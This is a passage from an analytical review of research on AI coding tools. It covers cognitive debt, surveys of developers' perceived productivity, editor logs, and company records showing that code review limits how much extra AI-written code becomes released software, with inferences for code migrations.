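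In most teams, though, the code's author is still around to answer questions and fix problems. Authors who know their code less well can help less, even if the code is tidy. An experiment in which strangers work on the code can't measure this loss.

### Cognitive debt

Borg and colleagues found no sign that AI made code harder to maintain, but they warn about "cognitive debt", the understanding that people fail to build up because a tool did the work, and that they may have to acquire later with more effort. They didn't measure it, and took the term from an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 people wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT had lower brain activity and remembered less of what they had written. Writing essays is rather different from developing software, and lower brain activity during a task doesn't show that people will need more effort later.

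Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies the term to teams and defines it as the erosion of their shared understanding of a system. Storey points out that developers have always worked with incomplete knowledge, but thinks the gap can now grow faster and is harder to notice.

The experiments by Martin-Lopez and colleagues and by Oertel and colleagues are better evidence because they tested people on their own programs. Oertel and colleagues also summarise four related studies, whose results are mixed. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned a new Python library with AI did worse on a later quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code. Qiao and colleagues found that Copilot improved people's performance on existing code without improving their understanding. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding with and without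 AI. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, students who built a website with a coding agent could recall and explain much less of their code than students who used a chatbot. This last result matters most for current practice because agents leave people with even less to do.

These findings show that a gap in understanding can exist soon after the work. To count as a debt, the gap must also cause problems later, and the evidence for that is mostly anecdotal. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mainly blog posts and articles by practitioners. These describe slower debugging, engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and repairs that take hours because nobody knows the code. The proposed remedies include keeping changes small enough to review in one sitting, writing down why the team made each decision, and refusing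 to merge code that its author can't explain. They sound sensible, but the review doesn't test whether they work.

### What might carry over to migration

None of these experiments used migrated code, so applying their results to migration is an inference. Whether the results hold there probably depends most on who understood the old program.

If the team knows the old program well and the new one keeps its structure, much of that knowledge should still apply. Sumner and Kling both knew their projects thoroughly before AI translated them, so they could look for familiar parts in the new code. They were probably in a better position to understand it than someone who asks an AI for an entirely new program. A version upgrade that changes a few lines per file leaves even less to relearn.

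The people who wrote many old business systems have left, so the team has no understanding of the code to lose by using AI. But translating such a system by hand would force someone to read it closely and work out what each rule was for, and AI lets the team skip this. The team may then end up with a new program that nobody understands either, although it is easier to hire developers who know the new language. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that hidden debt builds up more easily in systems full of old code than in new projects.

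This kind of ignorance is easy to overlook while the team can still compare outputs with the old program. Once someone asks for behaviour the old program never had, that comparison no longer helps, and a developer has to know where the change belongs and what it might break.

How much this matters depends partly on who does the later work. All three experiments banned AI from the follow-up task, but most developers now use it to maintain software. Martin-Lopez and colleagues suggest that agents may take over much of the debugging and maintenance, so that people need to know less about individual lines of code. They still expect people to oversee the work and take responsibility for it. The agent that migrated the shopping mall system left out purchase approvals, and a maintenance agent given only the new code would have no basis for restoring them.

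## Surveys: how answers depend on the question

A survey can cover thousands of programmers and all of their work, while a timed trial can take months to run and often covers fewer than a hundred programmers. But survey answers vary widely. In one recent survey, most programmers said AI saved them less than an hour a week, while in another the typical respondent reported working three times as fast. Some of this variation comes from differences in people and tools, but the questions also have a large effect.

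### Speed and value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average, but had used coding agents for only seven months. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

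The speed question is about how long people's current tasks would have taken without AI. Value means what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and METR asked about it in three ways:

- how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of them, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

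Someone who would have needed two months should answer "half" to the last question. But the answers to these two questions differed noticeably, which surprised METR. METR had also expected people to give a higher number for copies than for months, because several people have to coordinate their work, but the answers didn't clearly show this. Respondents evidently found it hard to put a number on value.

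Speed and value can differ because people choose different work once they have AI. METR gives the example of someone who spends 10% of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI makes no difference to the other 90%, the week's work would have taken

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

times as long without AI. If this person is an academic, the website may add very little to their research.

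### Three correct answers about one week

Suppose a developer has 40 hours and two kinds of work to choose from:

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A migration | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A minor dashboard | 20 | 2 | 1 |

Without AI, she completes two migrations. With AI, she completes the three migrations that are waiting, which takes 30 hours, and builds five dashboards in the remaining ten. There are three ways to calculate how much AI has helped her:

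| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much longer would her new output have taken by hand? | 160 hours ÷ 40 hours | 4 times |
| How much faster can she now produce her old output? | 40 hours ÷ 20 hours | 2 times |
| How much more valuable is her output? | 35 ÷ 20 | 1.75 times |

All three answers are correct. Asked in a survey how long her work would have taken without AI, she can truthfully say four times as long. But 100 of those 160 hours are for dashboards she would never have built by hand, and the dashboards account for only 5 of the 35 points of value.

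METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. For example, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) report in *Formal Uplift* that one of them began making personal apps once a model could produce a working one on the first attempt. Each app would previously have taken months, so the time saved was huge. But the added value was modest, because he had made almost no apps before, even when earlier AI tools had reduced the effort.

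Cunningham and Whitfill prove that, under certain conditions, the gain in value lies between the other two:

$$\text{gain on old tasks} \leq \text{gain in value} \leq \text{gain on new tasks}.$$

In one of METR's examples, AI makes one of two kinds of task five times as fast, and the three gains are 67%, 124% and 200%. The developer with the dashboards is an exception to the rule that the gain in value is at least as large as the gain on old tasks. Her gain in value is a factor of 1.75, while her gain on old tasks is a factor of 2. The proof of the rule assumes that doubling all of someone's output doubles its value, but she can't double her migrations from two to four when only three are waiting. If a fourth were waiting, she would spend the whole week on migrations, and all three gains would be a factor of 2.

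The limit matters for real migrations too, because once a company has moved all its programs to Java 17, being able to migrate them faster is of no further use. Also, if a company had put off a migration for years, the work was probably worth less to the company than the labour required, unless the company had misjudged its importance. Estimates of the hours AI saved on such a project therefore tend to overstate the benefit.

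The proof also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each kind of work and choose their tasks accordingly. METR's early-2025 trial is a good reason to doubt this, because developers in it thought AI was saving them time while it slowed them down.

### Checking METR's answers

METR gave respondents points for each sign of careless answering, such as speed and value answers that pointed in opposite directions, or a claim to have more experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general. It then removed the 10 people with more than five points, about 3% of the original 359. Only about a third of respondents had no problems, and the most common problem was a list of activities that added up to an impossible amount of working time. The median speed gain is sensitive to the cutoff METR chose, so the threefold figure is only a rough guide.

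The three measures of value were moderately correlated, which suggests that people had a fairly stable opinion. But that opinion can be wrong, since a developer who mistakenly believes that AI has doubled the value of her work can consistently answer "two months", "two copies" and "half".

The same problem affects the answers about other years. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure is close to what developers in its early-2025 trial believed about their speed at the time. Those developers were mistaken, so the agreement is not very reassuring.

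About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, but the response rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to finish a long survey about it. However, METR paid about 70% of respondents an average of $200, which should have attracted some people who were less interested.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they lowered their answers because they knew people had overestimated AI's benefits before. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer opportunities for AI to add value. The survey results don't show which explanation is correct.

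Time savings may be large even when gains in value are small. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. They are best read as a soft upper limit on the true benefit because they cover only tasks for which people chose to use the agent, which may include tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

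METR also examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated. Two others made claims about agents that METR found doubtful. A fifth seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, though this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. METR had too little information about the last two. These cases are a reason to distrust the highest answers, but they don't show whether the median is too high.

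METR also asked people how much they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their estimated salary for that month. This suggests that they value the tools, but METR considers it weak evidence of productivity. An AI model estimated the salaries from people's employers and locations, some people offered more than their entire estimated pay, and what an employee would pay doesn't reflect what the employer gains.

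For future surveys, METR recommends defining value carefully and giving priority to managers or productivity researchers over the people who do the work. Managers may be less influenced by how the work felt, though they also see less of it. Wording matters a great deal when companies use surveys to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) argued that the company's staff survey was weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

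### Satisfied with less than an hour a week

Programmers can also like a tool that saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey at the bank BNY Mellon, in which 2,898 engineers answered at least one of two questions about GitHub Copilot. Although 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

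The correlation between reported time savings and satisfaction was 0.34, so time savings account for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they reported saving at most half an hour a week. Over 100 reported saving more than two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

Interviews with 11 developers suggest why. They described benefits and worries that an estimate of minutes saved does not include. Several felt more self-sufficient because they could ask Copilot instead of interrupting a colleague. One, who worked on projects that required upgrading 30 to 40 libraries, no longer visited the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Others worried about losing technical skills or no longer feeling that the code was theirs.

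The interviews also suggest that Copilot's benefits depended on the type of work. One developer said that writing tests could take an hour with Copilot instead of a day. Another said that improving existing code meant spending 70% to 80% of the time on reading and only 10% to 20% on writing, so Copilot helped little if you already knew where the change belonged. Migrations often involve both kinds of work, and a single question about an average week combines them.

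The sample is much larger than METR's and includes most of the engineers at the bank who had access to Copilot. But engineers could skip questions they considered irrelevant, so people who had given up on Copilot may be missing. The highest answer was "2+ hours per week", so someone who saved two hours and someone who saved 20 had to choose the same option. People can also infer what a normal answer is from the options, and here the options implied that two hours was a lot.

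A smaller survey produced much higher numbers. Looi (2026), in *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 147 developers recruited through the author's email and social media contacts. Of these, 60% reported saving more than three hours on coding, and about 74% said AI had improved the quality of their code. The respondents used various tools, and people who answer a social media post about AI may be more enthusiastic about it than engineers filling in their employer's survey. The difference between the surveys therefore doesn't show that either group misjudged its savings.

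### Atlassian's ten hours a week

The highest reported weekly savings come from a 2025 survey by Atlassian, which sells software for planning and managing programming work, including an AI tool called Rovo Dev. Atlassian surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries. Of the developers, 99% said that AI saved them time, and 68% said it saved them more than ten hours a week. A year earlier, only 38% had reported saving any time, according to Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*.

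InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes the 2026 survey, in which the share of developers who reported saving ten hours or more a week fell to 26%. Only 28% said their work involved noticeably less friction than before AI.

AI probably did not become less useful, since the models improved greatly over that year. Different people may have answered, or developers may have begun to count the time they spend correcting AI output. Some may also have started comparing their work with the previous year, when they already had AI, instead of with a time before they had it. A measure that changes this much in a year is a poor basis for calculating what AI is worth to a company.

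Atlassian also has a commercial interest in both results. The 2025 figures made AI tools look extremely effective. The newer figures support the company's message, reported in *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* (Harris, 2026), that teams also have to fix the work around coding. Atlassian sells products for that purpose. The message may well be right, but it needs support from a source with less commercial interest in it.

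The surveys' answers are also hard to convert into one another. If a developer with a 40-hour week says AI makes her three times as fast, she may mean that this week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, a saving of 80 hours. Or she may mean that she can finish her old week's work in about 13 hours, a saving of 27. Neither number would be easy to compare with an answer of "2+ hours".

### Perceived and objective results

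Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI assistants and programmers' work. Between them, the papers used 187 different measures, but a typical paper used only about five. For the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, the researchers sorted 167 results by whether they came from people's perceptions or from objective measurements:

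| Result | Perceived (90 results) | Objective (77 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 71.1% | 54.5% |
| Neutral | 16.7% | 29.9% |
| Negative | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| Mixed | 5.6% | 1.3% |

Positive results are the most common in both columns, but objective measurements were about twice as likely to show harm.

Some of the difference may come from questions that make a bad result hard to report. A survey might ask people whether they agree that "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees may have noticed no change or may have become slower, and the answer doesn't distinguish between the two. When papers reported the share of people who gave each answer, Wittig and colleagues usually classified the result by the largest group, so a result would count as positive if 60% felt faster and 40% felt slower. None of the 37 results of this kind was negative.

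The comparison could also make perceptions look less accurate than they are. Researchers often test objective results for statistical significance, and a small study can easily miss a real benefit. The study would then count as neutral, while a survey in which most people noticed the same benefit would count as positive. The two columns also come largely from different studies of different people, and one paper can contribute several results, so Wittig and colleagues treat their statistical tests as exploratory.

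They also found that people could be critical of AI while benefiting from it. Five of the eight results on how people judged the AI itself were negative, mostly because of wrong code and made-up information. The IBM engineers had a similar view of their drafts.

### Survey answers beside editor logs

One way to look beyond perceptions is to record what programmers do. For Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, the software company JetBrains provided two years of activity logs from its code editors. The researchers compared 400 people who had used its AI assistant every month from April to October 2024 with 400 who had never used it. They also surveyed 62 developers who used AI:

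| | Survey of AI users | Logs: monthly trend with AI | Logs: monthly trend without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82.3% felt more productive | 587 more typed characters | 75 more typed characters |
| Editing | 43.5% edited code more often, 50% saw no change | 102 more deletions | 7.6 more deletions |
| Switching between tasks or windows | 25.8% switched more, 21% less | 6.4 more switches | 7.6 fewer switches |

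These are changes from one month to the next. After two years, the average AI user was typing about 14,000 more characters a month than at the start, or roughly six pages of text. The average person in the other group was typing about 1,800 more.

Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's work in ways they don't always notice. This is plausible, but the survey and the logs cover different people, so nobody's answers can be checked against their own activity. The two sources also agree fairly well on editing, since far more people reported editing code more often than less often. The monthly number of window switches grew by 6.4 each month, which adds up to about seven extra switches per working day after two years, an increase people are unlikely to have noticed.

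The faster growth in typing may not be due to AI either. The researchers chose AI users who had been active in every one of the last seven months, but the other group only had to be active in October 2022 and October 2024, and months without activity counted as zero. Some of that group may have programmed very little in between, which could make the AI users' typing appear to grow faster even if the assistant had no effect. Some may also have used ChatGPT or another tool that the logs didn't identify. The researchers note that the groups probably differed in motivation, experience and the work they did.

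Typed characters are a weak measure of productivity, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The measure excludes design, debugging and discussions with colleagues, and it counts a useful line the same as one that someone deletes a minute later. AI assistants are also supposed to reduce typing. If the logs record only keystrokes, even a long, useful suggestion adds almost nothing to the total when a programmer accepts it with one key.

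The measure would be especially misleading for migrations. Google's 39 identifier migrations took a year but changed only about 40 pages' worth of characters. A good migration can make a program shorter, as when a single call to a newer library replaces a page of old code.

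## Company records: more code, longer reviews and what gets released

A programmer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily deliver twice as much software, because people still have to review, test and release the code. Several recent studies use company and GitHub records to follow code through these steps. After adopting AI, programmers usually produced much more code, but the amount of finished software rose much less, and reviewers had more to do.

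### When reviewing can't keep up

Suppose a team can write 20 changes a week and review 24, so it releases 20. If AI doubles the speed of writing, the team writes 40 changes a week but can still review only 24, so releases rise by just 20%. The other 16 join a queue each week. After five weeks, 80 changes are waiting, which is more than three weeks' work for the reviewers. If AI-written changes also take 20% longer to review, the team can review only 20 a week and releases no more than it did before AI.

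In many teams the same people write and review code, so they can move hours from one to the other. Suppose a change takes three hours to write and one to review, so they can finish ten changes in a 40-hour week. If AI halves the writing time, each change takes two and a half hours and they can finish 16, which is 60% more but well short of double. If review time also rises to an hour and a half, they can finish only 13.

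Timed trials measure how fast individuals finish single tasks, so they can't show a queue building up across a team.

### 718 firms that adopted AI at different times

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for evidence of such a bottleneck in the records of 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track what their engineering teams do, and cover about 300 million events, including code changes, completed tasks and calendar meetings.

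The firms started using AI tools at different times, which allows a comparison called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose firm A starts using a coding agent in March and firm B doesn't start until the following year. A goes from 100 changes a month to 125, while B goes from 100 to 105 over the same months. B's increase is an estimate of how much A's output would have grown without the agent, so the agent's estimated effect is the remaining 20 changes a month.

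This works only if the firms would have developed similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the adoption date depends partly on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take. That is plausible, but if a firm reorganises its engineering department in the month it buys an agent, the method can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The researchers estimated the effects of assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat, separately from those of agents, which can complete longer tasks with less supervision. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review:

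| Effect of adopting the tool | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more (not significant) | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more (not significant) | 23% more |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small increase (not significant) | Small increase (not significant) |

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revisions. Chen and Stratton conclude that reviewing kept much of the extra code produced with agents from becoming extra output. Assistants, by contrast, probably added too few pull requests to put much pressure on reviewers.

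The measure of output comes from Jira, a system in which firms record tasks and whole projects. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton compare this limit with the 30% increase in lines of code, but AI may use more lines for the same job, so the 23% increase in pull requests is a fairer comparison. Output could have grown about half as much as pull requests, and the study might not have detected it.

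The tasks could have become bigger, which would hide a real gain. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed. Firms could also have used the time saved to employ fewer engineers. Employment did not change significantly, though the estimates for agents can't rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering staff.

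These results are from the August 2026 version of the paper. Chen and Stratton revised it in November with records up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) writes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the revision supports the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

### From code to releases on GitHub

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied individual developers instead of firms. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because developers who don't appear to use AI today may be using it privately.

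The estimates below are for developers who adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, and finally agents that work on their own:

| Activity | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase in commits to about 140%, and adding independent agents brought it to 180%. With all three, releases rose by only 30%.

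Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which each step of production needs both the output of the previous step and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number describes how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and at zero it can't do so at all. For a single step that gives both equal weight (an assumption chosen to keep the example simple), output would be

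$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ is the amount of code and $H$ is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The elasticity comes from the same shrinking gains it is supposed to explain, so it isn't independent evidence that people are holding up releases. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a team that publishes a new version every month will still publish 12 a year if each version contains twice as many improvements. Some of the extra code may be experiments or personal tools that nobody meant to release.

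The researchers also checked whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need more time to find them. Low use is less of a concern for a migration, since the old program usually has users already.

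The 180% increase in commits is nine times the 20% that Chen and Stratton found for agents. One likely reason is that Chen and Stratton compared whole firms, where some engineers may hardly use the tool, while Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had started using it. The GitHub estimate also adds up the effects of three kinds of tool and leaves out much of the internal software that organisations migrate.

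### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

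AI may not have caused all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among users and non-users alike, and may have come partly from AI tools that the usage logs didn't cover, or from something unrelated to AI. The researchers therefore put the effect of AI between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect of adoption, and neither was clearly different from zero.

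The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But productive developers may use AI more because they have more work to do, so this doesn't show that heavier use would triple anyone else's output.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. This is good evidence that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. It does not show that they accomplished twice as much, since AI may write longer code. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

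The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times because the company also had more active developers. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
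| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

Among changes that got written comments from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in early 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. The figure peaked at 114 hours. The company's overall times improved in 2026 mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

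Other organisations report something similar. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisation relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so had a commercial interest in the finding about review capacity.

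### How strong the evidence for a review bottleneck is

Both studies that examined reviews directly found that reviews took longer with AI. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments, but didn't go through more rounds of review. Chen and Stratton, however, found that changes needed revisions more often after firms adopted agents. The company that He and colleagues studied may have had better tools or more lenient reviewers than the average firm in Chen and Stratton's sample.

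A firm with longer reviews might not have delivered much more by hiring more reviewers, because testing, security checks or deciding what to build might then have held it back. O'Reilly quotes Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, who said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, but that verification, review and security now did. The matter is also unclear from the study by He and colleagues, although the company it covers let many changes bypass human review. The researchers had no records of released features or of what customers did with them, so they don't know how much the additional pull requests achieved.

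### Whether few reversals mean good code

If reviewers let more mistakes through, developers should have to undo more changes later. He and colleagues counted reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, and found that their share of all pull requests fell slightly as the company produced more code. This is mildly reassuring, because a sudden collapse in quality would probably have raised that share.

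Reverts per developer rose by about 40% with AI, while all pull requests rose by 80%, so reverts made up a smaller share of the total even though there were more of them. For customers who depend on a program, the number of failures may matter more than the share.

Developers also often correct a mistake with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these corrected old faults or new ones. They found that within a week of submitting an AI-written change, developers were more likely to submit a fix to the same repository, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by about as much. This suggests that the developers were busier, though the comparison misses faults that someone else fixed or that were found much later.

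Someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can undo it. If fewer people read the code, some faults may survive for longer, which keeps the number of reversals low even though the faults are still there. For example, a payroll program with a wrong year-end calculation could run for months before anyone complains. The researchers reasonably claim only that quality didn't drop suddenly, and they don't rule out other downsides.

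### What NAV's developers felt and what they committed

Developers' accounts of their work can differ from records of their own activity. *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 26,317 commits in 703 repositories at NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration. The commits came from 25 developers who used Copilot and 14 who didn't, and covered the year before NAV introduced the tool and the year after.

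In the second year, the Copilot users committed more than twice as often as the others, but they had been just as far ahead the year before. The gap is clearly a selection effect, since the developers who volunteered for Copilot already wrote more code. After they adopted it, the lines they added per week rose from 188 to 200, and their number of commits hardly changed. None of the changes in activity was statistically significant.

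Yet all 25 users reported that their productivity had stayed the same or increased, including some who were committing less than before. The correlation between the change in productivity they reported and the change in their commits was 0.17, which could easily be chance. With so few people, a moderate correlation is also possible, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.25 to 0.55.

The developers may have overestimated the benefit, but commits are also a poor measure of what they described. One developer said they were less likely to spend a whole day stuck on a problem, and that spending less time on routine code and looking up syntax made the day flow better. Commit counts, like counts of typed characters, also leave out time spent on design or helping a colleague. A developer who spends three days finding an error and fixes it in one line would show little activity by either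 measure.

Company records are much better than surveys for tracking some kinds of behavior. Few reviewers would report that they had started approving twice as many changes without comment, and they might not know it. But the records don't show how tired the reviewers were, how difficult the changes were to understand or how valuable they were. An approval without comment may follow half an hour of careful reading or a five-second glance.

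### How a migration might load reviewers

None of these studies separates migrations from other work, so applying their findings to migration is an inference, but the company reports on migration are consistent with it. Reviewers limited the pace of Google's JUnit migration. At Bloomberg, the owners of most projects that received an AI-written change hadn't decided whether to accept it after at least two months.

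The age of the code may also affect how much AI helps, which matters because most migrations start from an old program. At the company that ordered a doubling of output, adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the rise was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the difference may not be due to age.

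An agent can produce migration changes much faster than people can review them. If it prepares 1,000 similar changes overnight and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews will take 83 hours in total. Ten people each reviewing for an hour a day would need more than eight working days. Meanwhile, other developers keep editing the same files, so some of the waiting changes will probably need to be redone.

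Similar changes should become quicker to review, because people soon learn what a correct one looks like. But someone who has approved 50 nearly identical changes may well miss an important difference in the next one. To save time, a team could check only a random sample. If the AI had made a mistake in 5% of 1,000 changes, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty change. If only one change was wrong, the chance would be 6%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find an error that the AI keeps repeating, but the team would have to rely on its tests to catch a rare one.

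The extra work also often falls on people outside the team running the migration. If each of the 306 reviewers of Google's identifier migrations spent only four hours on them over the year, the total would be 1,224 hours, or about seven months of full-time work for one person.
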